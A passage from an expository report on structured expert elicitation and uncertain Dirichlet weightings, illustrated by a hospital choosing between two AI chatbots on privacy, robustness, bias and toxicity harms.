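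In this last step, the members say what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, rather than what they believe themselves. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains that this addresses a question one can ask of any group distribution: "Whose probability distribution is this?" An average of twelve distributions may match nobody's beliefs, and an agreed one may be only a compromise. With this method, the distribution represents the beliefs of the observer, though the observer is imaginary. A security officer who expects 60 leaks can accept that an impartial listener would also take the nurses' lower figures seriously, without giving up her own view. But nobody can check what the observer would think, so a forceful member can claim that the observer agrees with him.

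SHELF is meant to keep information from being lost because people never talk, but it brings back the risks of meetings. O'Hagan lists several: junior members defer to senior ones, like-minded members dominate together, the panel overlooks quiet people, and the search for consensus produces a distribution that is too narrow. Collecting individual judgments at the start helps because it leaves a record of what people thought before anyone spoke.

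The order of the group questions can also shift the answers. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, and the pattern held almost without exception in each of ten courses. If the hospital's facilitator first asks for the probability of more than 100 leaks, the panel's distribution will probably be higher than if she starts with 10. She could start near the middle of the individual answers, or alternate between high and low values.

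Evidence that SHELF is more accurate than mathematical pooling is thin. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared it with equal weighting and Cooke's classical model, but used judgments from an elicitation for one clinical trial, and one panel can't show which method is better in general. Comparisons like this are also hard to interpret if the pooled judgments come from before the discussion and the SHELF distribution from after it, because the discussion could explain any difference. A fairer test would also collect private judgments after the discussion and pool those.

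### Showing numbers, reasons or both

In one experiment, Dalkey found that sharing reasons as well as numbers did not make a group more accurate. Students whose second answers fell outside the first round's middle half explained them, and everyone read a summary of the explanations along with the new median and quartiles. A comparison group saw only the numbers. But the students were sharing opinions about almanac facts, and Dalkey cautions that hard information might have had a different effect. A nurse on the hospital's panel might provide such information by reporting that patients routinely paste whole clinic letters into the chat, which the security staff may not have known.

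More recent work gives more support to sharing reasons. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need to see the reasoning behind others' answers to improve their own. Their tournament data are loosely consistent with this. Participants' ranges narrowed after the discussion, but the more active participants had only more accurate best guesses, not clearly narrower ranges. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues suspect that people narrowed their ranges because they saw other people's. If so, participants became more confident from seeing others' numbers and more accurate from seeing their reasons, though a study without a control group can't establish this.

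Evidence on showing reasons alone is scarcer. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, had its forecasters exchange arguments in a structured discussion without formally showing them the group's first predictions, and found that this improved accuracy. But the forecasters could still mention their predictions to one another, so the result may not reflect reasons alone. The hospital could separate the influence of reasons from that of numbers on its own panel by circulating the reasons first, letting members revise, and only then showing the numbers. If members' judgments change mostly after they see the numbers, the hospital should suspect conformity.

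### Agreement without accuracy

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues object that agreement in a Delphi panel is easy to mistake for accuracy. They cite reviews in which answers converged over the rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. They argue that IDEA avoids this problem because panelists don't have to agree. Panelists give their final answers privately, and the organizers report any remaining disagreement to whoever makes the decision.

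This is a good reply to SHELF-style consensus but a weaker one to Delphi. Dalkey's version of Delphi didn't require agreement either, and its answers still clustered around the median. Privacy removes the social pressure to agree, but the members have still seen the graph. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues have a better defense in their own data, where participants' answers were about as strongly correlated after discussion as before. The hospital can run a similar check by comparing its panel's two rounds. If the second-round answers are much closer together and nobody can name a fact or a misreading that explains why, the hospital should report the wider first-round spread.

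### What the facilitator controls

Members of a Delphi panel communicate only through the facilitator, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. She decides which reasons to circulate and how to word them. In IDEA, the facilitator chooses which answers the panel discusses, and in SHELF she also decides when the panel has agreed.

Small choices by the facilitator can therefore bias the result. If she asks only the member who said 200 to explain his answer, he learns that only high answers need defending, so she should also ask the member who said 4. The hospital also shouldn't choose the manager who wants to launch the chatbot as facilitator. SHELF's developers believe that an untrained facilitator can run a competent session by following their documentation carefully. That may be true of the forms and the order of the steps, but it probably takes practice to keep a senior surgeon from deciding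 for the group what the impartial observer would believe.

### Panels on weights

All this evidence concerns questions of fact. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues restrict IDEA to such questions, but organizations have long used Delphi for values too, for example by asking members to divide 100 points among objectives. Dalkey proposed treating these weights as estimates of a correct answer if the answers form a reasonable pattern instead of scattering arbitrarily, if they converge after feedback, and if two similar panels reach similar results.

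Convergence is an odd test to include, since Dalkey's experiments show how much of it can come from the pull of the median. The hospital's panel could also fail the test without anyone being mistaken, if patients and lawyers still care about different things after hearing each other's views. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little when stating personal values.

A patient who lowers her estimate of leaks after seeing the panel's median may be learning from people who know more. But if she lowers her weight on privacy after seeing the median weight, the panel loses the opinion it recruited her to give. The hospital can let members discuss their weights, because someone may have misread a scale or overlooked a way a leak could hurt people. But it should circulate the reasons without the median, collect the final weights in private, and keep a record of each member's weights.

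## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Delphi and IDEA count every member's answer equally, and in SHELF the members settle whose view prevails through discussion. The hospital could instead test the members and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method for this is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Scientists have used it to assess an erupting volcano on Montserrat, and the World Health Organization has used it to study food-borne disease.

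The test consists of *seed questions*, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness. The question was how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that US inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200. Few experts would know that number, but someone who understands the subject should be able to give a sensible range.

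An expert states three values for each seed and each question the panel really has to answer. The true number should have a 5 percent chance of falling below the first value, a 50 percent chance of falling below the second (her median) and a 95 percent chance of falling below the third.

### The calibration score

The three values create four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should land in these bins with probabilities *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. After *N* seeds, the organizers work out the share *s* of true answers that landed in each bin and calculate

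T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k/p_k)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of T, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. The organizers look it up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard reference for tests of this kind.

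Suppose the hospital's security officer answers 10 seeds. Two true answers fall below her lowest value, three between that and her median, three between her median and her highest value, and two above it. Then

T = 20·(0.2·ln 4 + 0.3·ln 0.67 + 0.3·ln 0.67 + 0.2·ln 4) = 6.2

and her score is about 0.10. For a nurse with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, T is 2.1 and the score is 0.55. Narrow ranges aren't the only way to lose points. With counts of 0, 1, 8 and 1, an expert's ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten, as they should, but she scores only 0.06 because nine of the ten answers are above her median.

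Ten seeds allow only rough distinctions. A score of 1 would require half a true answer in each end bin, so even the best possible counts (1, 4, 4 and 1) score 0.83. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two imaginary experts who give identical ranges for ten seeds. One scores 0.83. The other gets four medians exactly right but scores 0.39, because the model counts an answer equal to the median in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane conclude that nobody should read much into such differences. This is sound advice, but the model multiplies each expert's weight by the score, so the expert with the better medians would get less than half the weight of the other.

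### From scores to weights

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each seed, the organizers choose an overall range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, usually with 10 percent added at each end. The information score is

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k/r_k)

where r_k is the share of the overall range that bin *k* takes up. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the values 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the range thus roughly doubles the score. But a wide range can also score well if most of the probability is concentrated in part of it. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, the values 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

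The organizers average each expert's information score over all the seed questions and multiply that average by her calibration score. Her weight is proportional to this product, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

| Expert | Bin counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.76 |
| Security officer | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.150 | 0.23 |
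| Lawyer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The lawyer gave the narrowest ranges but, by design, gets almost no weight. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, information scores on a panel typically differ by a factor of less than 3, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

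With a cut-off of 0.05, the lawyer gets no weight, the nurse gets 0.77 and the security officer gets 0.23. The hospital uses these weights to average their distributions. If the nurse gives a 10 percent chance of more than 40 leaks and the security officer gives a 50 percent chance, the pooled chance is about 19 percent.

The cut-off encourages honesty because, with it, experts who expect many seeds maximize their expected score by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, and Cooke describes three options. The organizers can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that everyone gets some weight. They can also try every possible cut-off, score each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose pool scores best. This last option, called optimization, often gives weight to only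 one or two experts.

*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) explains why Cooke did not simply average a score like the Brier score over the seeds. It compares two imaginary forecasters who each spread 1,000 rain forecasts evenly from 5 to 95 percent. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50 percent and never when it is below. A rule equivalent to the Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher, which Cooke considers a mistake because that forecaster's probabilities are badly off. However, someone who took an umbrella whenever the forecast passed 50 percent would be right every day with the second forecaster and wrong on 250 days with the first. Whether calibration should come first depends on what the forecasts are for. The hospital needs the probabilities themselves to work out expected numbers of harms, so it has more reason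 than the umbrella carrier to side with Cooke.

### The record of performance weighting

Most experts do badly on this test. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later found that about three quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy.

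Pools are much better calibrated than individual experts. Hanea and Nane scored three pools for each of 74 studies, one with equal weights and two with performance weights, and only 6.7 percent of the pools scored below 0.05. So averaging people's distributions corrects most of the miscalibration, even with equal weights. Performance weights therefore have to be justified by how much they improve on equal weights.

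In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared the two kinds of pool by the product of calibration and information. Performance weighting scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies. This was an easy test because they scored the pools on the same seeds that had set the weights. A proper test would use the panels' actual questions, but the answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with about 80 percent of each study's seeds, scored both pools on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split.

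Performance weighting then won in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. But the performance-weighted pool's score was typically 1.44 times that of the equally weighted pool on the held-out seeds, down from 3.36 times on the original ones (both geometric means). Ratios in individual studies ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5. The best predictor of success was whether the panel included at least one very well-calibrated expert.

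The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out seeds, the performance-weighted pools were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern in their 49 studies. Performance weighting won in 42 of them when the calibration and informativeness scores were multiplied, but its average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. A hospital that mainly fears underestimating the worst case might still reasonably choose the wider ranges from equal weighting.

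For best guesses, most of the improvement has little to do with performance. The usual shortcut is to average everyone's medians, which gave 533 positive samples on the salmonella question. Over 570 seeds, the error of this shortcut was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median, and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. The hospital would therefore get most of the benefit by asking for ranges and averaging whole distributions with equal weights. (The comparison also favored performance weights somewhat, because it used the seeds that had set them.)

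### Whether experts really differ

Performance weights make sense only if some experts consistently perform better than others. The *random expert hypothesis* is that differences in performance are noise, caused by fatigue, distraction or the particular choice of seed questions. To test it, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each scrambled expert had one randomly chosen member's answer to the first seed question, another's to the second, and so on. They did this 1,000 times per study and compared the scrambled panels with the real one.

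If the hypothesis were true, a real panel's average calibration score would rank in the top 5 percent of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may hold in about a fifth of the studies, so on most panels the differences between people are not just luck.

This result is weaker evidence against equal weighting than they think. Experts can differ in skill even if ten seed questions measure the differences too poorly for the weights to help. Only tests on new questions can show whether the weights help.

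### Objections and replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights reward honest answers to each question and how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. To test the second, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

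Cooke replied that this test is unfair because removing a seed raises the weight of experts who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, and the pool gives tails a probability of 0.5. If someone removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The same happens whichever toss is removed. The objection is fair, but the example also shows how much a single observation can change the weights.

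Cooke instead split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. But each of the 13 studies supplied two comparisons involving the same experts, so the result is weaker evidence than 26 independent trials would be.

Flandoli and colleagues proposed a rival model in 2011 and tested it on five datasets. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weighting generally beat both equal weighting and the rival model on calibration, although Flandoli and colleagues are often listed among its critics. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies and no significant advantage in 40. Colson and Cooke point out that neither team's figures match those from the standard software, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

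Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies to one such evaluation, by Bolger and Rowe, and objects that it did not use the public data on experts' performance. Those data do favor Cooke's method, but Cooke and close collaborators produced much of the analysis, and the method's advantage on new questions is modest.

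### When the seeds are related

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose eight of the hospital's ten seeds concern error rates of the same chatbot, and the vendor improves it just before the tests. All eight rates come out lower than anyone expected. Most of the true answers then fall in a well-calibrated expert's lower bins, and she gets a very poor score even though a single unexpected change lowered all eight rates.

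In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated how often this happens to perfectly calibrated experts. About 5 percent of them should score below 0.05. The table compares unrelated seeds with the most strongly related ones in the simulation. The last column gives the number of independent seeds that would carry as much information as the related ones.

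| Seeds | Below 0.05, unrelated seeds | Below 0.05, related seeds | Effective number of related seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 13 |

Adding more seed questions of the same kind makes the problem worse, because the test gets stricter much faster than the questions add information. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they provide no more information than about 15 independent ones, however many there are.

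The simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with the effective number of seeds. If the effective number for the hospital's 10 seeds is only 6, the nurse's calibration score rises from 0.55 to 0.74, the security officer's from 0.10 to 0.29 and the lawyer's from 0.002 to 0.03. Without a cut-off, their weights become 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, so the nurse's lead is much smaller. The standard software has a setting that makes this adjustment, but users had no principled way to choose its value until Calleo worked out how to estimate it.

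The estimate can't be very precise. If all the true answers are higher than an expert's medians, she may be biased, or one unexpected factor may have raised them all, and one set of answers isn't enough to fully distinguish the two explanations. When the seed questions were most strongly related, 6 to 13 percent of calibrated experts still scored below 0.05 after Calleo's correction.

Fairer scores also didn't produce better weights. Calleo measured how well pools predicted new quantities in simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds. With strongly related seeds and no cut-off, the pool's average error was 0.834 times that of equal weighting with the original scores and 0.858 times with the corrected ones. On a second panel, where most experts were well calibrated, the figures were 0.808 and 0.829. The original scores penalized every expert too heavily, but they penalized the miscalibrated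 experts most, which helped the pool. Calleo therefore recommends the correction for interpreting scores, not for improving predictions.

The cut-off made more difference than the correction did. Optimized pools, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, did little or no better than equal weighting in these simulations. If the hospital uses performance weights at all, it should probably give every expert some weight.

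Real panels have the same problem. Calleo examined three studies with 18 to 21 seeds each, many of them about the same kind of quantity in different regions and years. In one study, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. In the main analysis, each study's seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, though other plausible assumptions gave 8 to 15. Correcting for this did not make any panel as a whole look well calibrated. But across 45 published studies, treating the seeds as equivalent to half as many independent ones reduced the share of experts who scored below 0.05 from 75 to 53 percent. Some of the experts' apparent miscalibration may therefore be shared bad luck.

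Related seeds also weaken the tests on held-out questions. If a random split puts some of the attack counts in each part, an expert who correctly guessed that the year would be violent does well on both. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds together when splitting the questions.

### Seed questions for AI harms

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the same field as the real questions to ones from a neighboring field. They also prefer seeds about results that don't exist yet, because nobody can have seen the answers. They want seeds to have the same format as the real questions and to require judgment instead of memory. They recommend at least 15 seeds for a workshop of a day or more; Cooke originally suggested eight to ten.

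The hospital could get seeds from several places:

- **Unpublished test results.** How many of 1,000 extraction attempts will make Model B leak a record? How many of 500 medication questions with spelling errors will Model A get wrong? The hospital can ask the panel first and run the tests afterward.
- **Incident counts by category.** How many new entries about leaked personal data will the AI Incident Database add next quarter? Such counts depend heavily on what journalists report, so an expert could do well by understanding the news better than she understands chatbots.
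- **Audit outcomes.** If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from a trial, in how many will they find advice that a clinician would call unsafe?
- **The hospital's own records.** How many letters went to the wrong patient last year? This is an existing result from a neighboring field, Hanea and Nane's last resort, but it is cheap to look up.

Seed questions work badly when the answer is likely to be a very small count. If the hospital audits ten departments and an expert's median is one failure, the only lower number she can give for her 5th percentile is zero, which implies a 5 percent chance of fewer than zero failures. A question about 1,000 conversations works better than one about ten departments. People who help write the seed questions can't be on the panel that answers them.

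Many of these seeds would be related. The two candidate models may share training data or safety methods, so they often have the same weaknesses. A software update can change every test result in the same month, and a scandal can raise the counts for several kinds of incident at once. If one automatic classifier grades all the toxicity tests, its errors affect all of those seeds.

The hospital can limit the damage by drawing seeds from many sources. Suppose it has 15 seeds, and surprises have a correlation of 0.5 within a source and 0 between sources. By Calleo's formula, three sources with five seeds each are equivalent to about 8 independent seeds, and five sources with three seeds each are equivalent to between 10 and 11. The hospital should also record the model, harm dimension, period and source of each seed, because it can't estimate the correlations without them.

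### Facts, not values

A seed question can't be about how bad a leak is, because there is no answer to check. Hanea and Nane describe the classical model as measuring people's performance "as uncertainty assessors", and a good score doesn't qualify someone for anything else. The scores can help the hospital pool estimates of *r*, the number of harmful events in the earlier formula for weights, but not judgments of *v*, the badness of each event.

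The two are easy to mix up if the hospital asks only for finished weights. Suppose the nurse and a patient expect the same numbers of leaks and biased decisions, but the patient thinks biased decisions are worse, so she gives privacy a weight of 0.25 and the nurse gives it 0.5. If the patient's ranges on the seeds were far too narrow, performance weighting would produce a pooled privacy weight close to 0.5. Her view of how bad biased decisions are would then count for little because she was overconfident about how many letters went astray, even though she and the nurse agree on the relevant facts.

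## Representing uncertain weights and testing whether they change the decision

The nurse who divided 100 points among the hospital's four dimensions gave robustness a weight of 0.4, privacy 0.3, bias 0.2 and toxicity 0.1. With those weights, Model A beats Model B by only 77 to 75.5. Model B would win if the weight for privacy rose to 0.35 and the other weights shrank in proportion. The hospital therefore also needs to know how firmly she holds her weights, such as whether she would have been just as happy with 0.35 for privacy.

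### The Dirichlet distribution

The standard way to record this is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter for each dimension, a1 to an, and the density at any weighting is proportional to

w1^(a1 − 1) · w2^(a2 − 1) · ... · wn^(an − 1)

Let A be the total of the parameters a_i. The weight of dimension i then has mean m_i = a_i/A and variance m_i(1 − m_i)/(A + 1). The proportions between the parameters determine the mean weights, and a larger total makes the weightings cluster more closely around those means.

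For the nurse's weights, A = 10 gives the parameters 4, 3, 2 and 1, and A = 40 gives 16, 12, 8 and 4. The means are the same, but the standard deviations are about half as large with A = 40.

| Harm dimension | Mean weight | Standard deviation, A = 10 | Standard deviation, A = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Privacy | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Bias | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
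| Toxicity | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Each weight's marginal distribution, which describes that weight on its own, is a beta distribution with parameters a_i and A − a_i. With A = 10, the nurse's weight on robustness has a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.17 and 0.66. With A = 40, the range is 0.28 to 0.53.

### Eliciting the distribution

Once the hospital has the mean weights, it needs only A. It can ask the nurse about the weight she would settle on after much longer reflection. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her weight on robustness would end up between 0.33 and 0.47. If her uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.10. Solving the variance formula for A gives

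A = m(1 − m)/variance − 1

which is about 21. The hospital could also estimate A from a retest. If panel members' weights on privacy typically change by 0.10 between two sessions, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and A is about 41.

When the hospital asks the nurse about a second weight, her answer may not fit the same Dirichlet distribution as her first. Suppose she says there is an even chance that her weight on privacy would end up between 0.27 and 0.33. That implies a total, A, of about 105, but the first weight implied 21, and a Dirichlet distribution has only one total. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, write that separately elicited marginals will almost certainly not fit any Dirichlet distribution. The means have to sum to 1 and every marginal has to imply the same total, but people answering one question at a time have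 no reason to make their answers meet these conditions.

When an expert's answers imply different totals, the usual repair is a compromise between them. *Dirichlet elicitation*, a guide to software for SHELF, gives an example in which an expert judged what proportions of children in intensive care with a severe bacterial infection would recover well, survive with lasting damage, or die. The expert gave a median and quartiles for each proportion, and these implied totals of 45.3, 20.9 and 29.0, where a higher total means more certainty. The software used 30.4, which made the expert look less sure about good recoveries than the original answers did and more sure about lasting damage. A more cautious setting uses the smallest total, 20.9. The software then reports what the fitted distribution implies, such as an 80 percent chance that between 43 and 66 percent of the children recover well, so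 the expert can object.

Zapata-Vázquez, O'Hagan and Bastos (2014), in *Eliciting expert judgements about a set of proportions*, ask more questions than the distribution has parameters. The extra answers can conflict with the others, so they help show whether a Dirichlet distribution is a reasonable description of what the person thinks. The nurse's totals of 21 and 105 are so far apart that the hospital should go back to her before accepting any compromise.

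*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) replaces quartiles with limits that the person is virtually certain of. The nurse might say that robustness deserves at least 0.25, privacy 0.15, bias 0.10 and toxicity 0.05. These minimums add up to 0.55, so no weight can exceed its minimum by more than 0.45, and robustness can't go above 0.70. The hospital then picks the most likely weighting within these limits, and a computer finds the A that puts 99 percent of the probability inside them. People may find minimum weights easier to state than quartiles, but the method hides conflicts like the one between 21 and 105, because the person never says how sure they are about each weight separately.

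### Richer distributions

With four dimensions, the Dirichlet distribution has four parameters. Setting the mean weights takes three of them, since the fourth mean follows from the others, and this leaves a single number to describe all the uncertainty. Elfadaly and Garthwaite (2016), in *Eliciting Dirichlet and Gaussian copula prior distributions for multinomial models*, consider this too rigid for many purposes. In particular, any two weights are negatively correlated. For the nurse's robustness and privacy weights, the correlation is −0.53, whatever A is.

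Their example is an election in which a high vote for one radical party probably means a high vote for the others too. A lawyer on the hospital's panel might similarly be unsure whether violations of patients' rights matter more than clinical errors. His weights on privacy and bias should then rise and fall together, which no Dirichlet distribution allows.

More flexible distributions divide the total weight in steps. Robustness gets a share of the total, privacy gets a share of what is left, and bias gets a share of what is left after that. The generalized Dirichlet distribution gives each share its own beta distribution, which requires six parameters for four dimensions. Elfadaly and Garthwaite's method also lets the shares be correlated, using a Gaussian copula, and requires nine parameters. Mikkola and colleagues list mixtures of several Dirichlet distributions, which can describe a panel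 that has split into camps.

A patient who struggles to give one weight will find it hard to answer the additional questions, such as how her weight on bias would change if her weight on privacy turned out to be 0.4. For most panels, a Dirichlet distribution with a cautious total is probably good enough. The hospital should consider other distributions only if members describe doubts like the lawyer's.

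### Counting how often each option wins

With a distribution over weightings, the hospital can test whether its uncertainty about the weights changes the decision. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a computer draws thousands of weightings from the distribution, calculates every option's weighted sum under each, and counts how often each option comes first, second and so on. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) defines the two main results. An option's *rank acceptability index* is the probability that it takes a given place, and the *pairwise winning index* is the probability that one option beats another. If the test scores are uncertain, the computer can draw them at random too.

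The hospital could draw its weightings from several distributions.

| Distribution of the weightings | Model A wins |
|---|---|
| The nurse's means, A = 10 | 62% |
| The nurse's means, A = 40 | 69% |
| All weightings equally likely | 66% |
| Only weightings with the nurse's ranking, all equally likely | 80% |

These percentages are shares of weightings, so 62 percent is not the chance that Model A will harm fewer patients. Model A's lead is so small that A would have to exceed 500 for Model A to win under 95 percent of weightings. Nobody knows their own weights that precisely. The last row is higher partly because the weightings that match the nurse's ranking give robustness an average weight of 0.52, which is more than she gave it.

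The ranks below first place matter when there are more options. *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis*, which applies the method to health systems, points out that an extreme option may rank first for some experts and near the bottom for others. An option that usually ranks second may then be the better compromise.

Drug companies already use the method to weigh benefits against risks. In the survey *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment*, a respondent reported that their company was expanding its use and more or less relied on end users' preferences for the weights. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* describes a comparison of the weight-loss drug rimonabant with a placebo, in which small changes to the weights would have changed the preferred treatment. Those weights came from a basic website survey of team members.

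### Why a flat distribution is not neutral

When analysts know nothing about the weights, they usually treat all weightings as equally likely, using a "flat" Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. This starting point depends on how someone divided up the harms, so it is less neutral than it looks.

Suppose the hospital merges bias and toxicity into one dimension, as the MIT repository does. The parameters of merged dimensions add, so the flat distribution with parameters 1, 1, 1 and 1 becomes one with parameters 1, 1 and 2. The merged dimension has a mean weight of 0.5, and privacy and robustness have 0.25 each. But an analyst who started with the three-item list would have used the parameters 1, 1 and 1, which give each dimension a mean weight of one third. The chance that privacy gets more than half the weight is 12.5 percent with the four-item list and 25 percent with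 the three-item list.

This can affect the decision. With a flat distribution over four dimensions, Model A wins 66 percent of the time. With a flat distribution over three, and the merged weight split equally between bias and toxicity, it wins only 53 percent. Nobody's opinion has changed, and the test results are the same. (People shift weight toward split categories too, but here the mathematics does it without them.)

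A flat distribution also contains many weightings that nobody would defend. With four dimensions, about half of them give at least one dimension a weight below 0.05. Baweja (2026) ran into this problem in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, which rates seven designs for satellite navigation and timing systems on seven categories. With a flat distribution, the usual winner lost in 5.3 percent of draws. When Baweja raised every parameter of the distribution from 1 to 20, that figure fell to nearly zero. But raising all the parameters equally pulls the weightings toward equal weights, so the drop shows that the winner is stable for people who want roughly equal weights, but not whether it is stable for people who care mostly about one category.

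The winner changed in 5.3 percent of draws on average, but the rate varied widely between situations. Under jamming and other attacks, one design was so much better that the winner changed in only about 1 percent of draws. Under normal conditions, where the designs were closer, it changed in 22 percent. Baweja concludes that a single score is safe only when a buyer needs it least, which is when one design dominates.

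Arcidiacono and colleagues would replace the flat distribution with one based on the decision maker's own choices. The nurse would compare a few chatbots she knows well, and a computer would discard every weighting that contradicts a preference she is sure of. She could also say that she only leans toward one chatbot over another. The computer then picks a reference weighting and gives more probability to weightings near it, so as to make her stated preferences as probable as possible. She doesn't have to answer questions about percentiles, but she does have to know some chatbots well enough to compare them, and a nurse at a hospital buying its first one may not know any.

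### Preference sampling

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) applies the same idea to language models under the name *preference sampling*. A user picks the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a computer draws many weightings from it, and each model's trustworthiness score is the share of weightings under which it comes first. Steinle tested this on published results from two sets of trustworthiness tests, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, which covered models that are now old. With flat distributions, GPT-4 scored highest on TrustLLM, at 44.8 percent, and Llama 2 scored highest on DecodingTrust, at 56.3 percent.

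Steinle presents the parameters as a way for users to express what they care about and how confident they are. To show the effect of confidence, Steinle raised the privacy parameter on TrustLLM while leaving the other five at 1. Llama 2's share of the wins rose from 44.0 percent with the privacy parameter at 2 to 99.3 percent with it at 10.

This doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because raising one parameter also changes the mean weights. Raising privacy's parameter from 1 to 10, with the other five still at 1, increases the parameter total from 6 to 15 and privacy's mean weight from 0.17 to 0.67. Llama 2 did well on privacy, so most of its gain probably came from the extra weight.

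With every parameter at 1, the hospital's Model B wins 34 percent of the time. If the hospital raises only the privacy parameter to 10, Model B wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. If it raises all four parameters to 10, which increases confidence without changing the means, Model B wins only 20 percent of the time. A user who wanted to express more confidence in equal weights but raised only one parameter would therefore buy the wrong model.

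The remedy is to ask for the mean weights and the total A separately, then multiply them to get the parameters. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (2022) writes the Dirichlet distribution this way, as a list of means and one positive number for the concentration. The hospital can then change either its emphasis or A without changing the other.

Counting wins has other drawbacks, some of which Steinle acknowledges. A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20. The shares also depend on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a Model C almost identical to Model A, and the two split Model A's 66 percent of the wins evenly, getting 33 percent each. Model B then ranks first with 34 percent. The pairwise winning index avoids this because Model A still beats Model B under 66 percent of weightings.

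Steinle also found that 11 of the 21 models on TrustLLM were undominated, meaning that no other model was better on everything, but only 5 of the 11 came first in any of 100 million draws. Steinle concludes that the other six should not count as trustworthy, since hardly anyone's preferences would select them. But this assumes that people choose by weighted sums. Suppose three models score 100 and 20, 20 and 100, and 50 and 50 on two dimensions. The third can never win a weighted sum, because one of the others always scores at least 60. But if the hospital requires at least 40 on each dimension, only the third model qualifies.

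### Six sets of weights for the same models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how weights affect the ranking of AI models. They scored 121 language models on nine dimensions, including privacy, fairness, false information and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. They then took the 15 models with the best average scores and ranked them under six profiles, each a set of weights for a different use.

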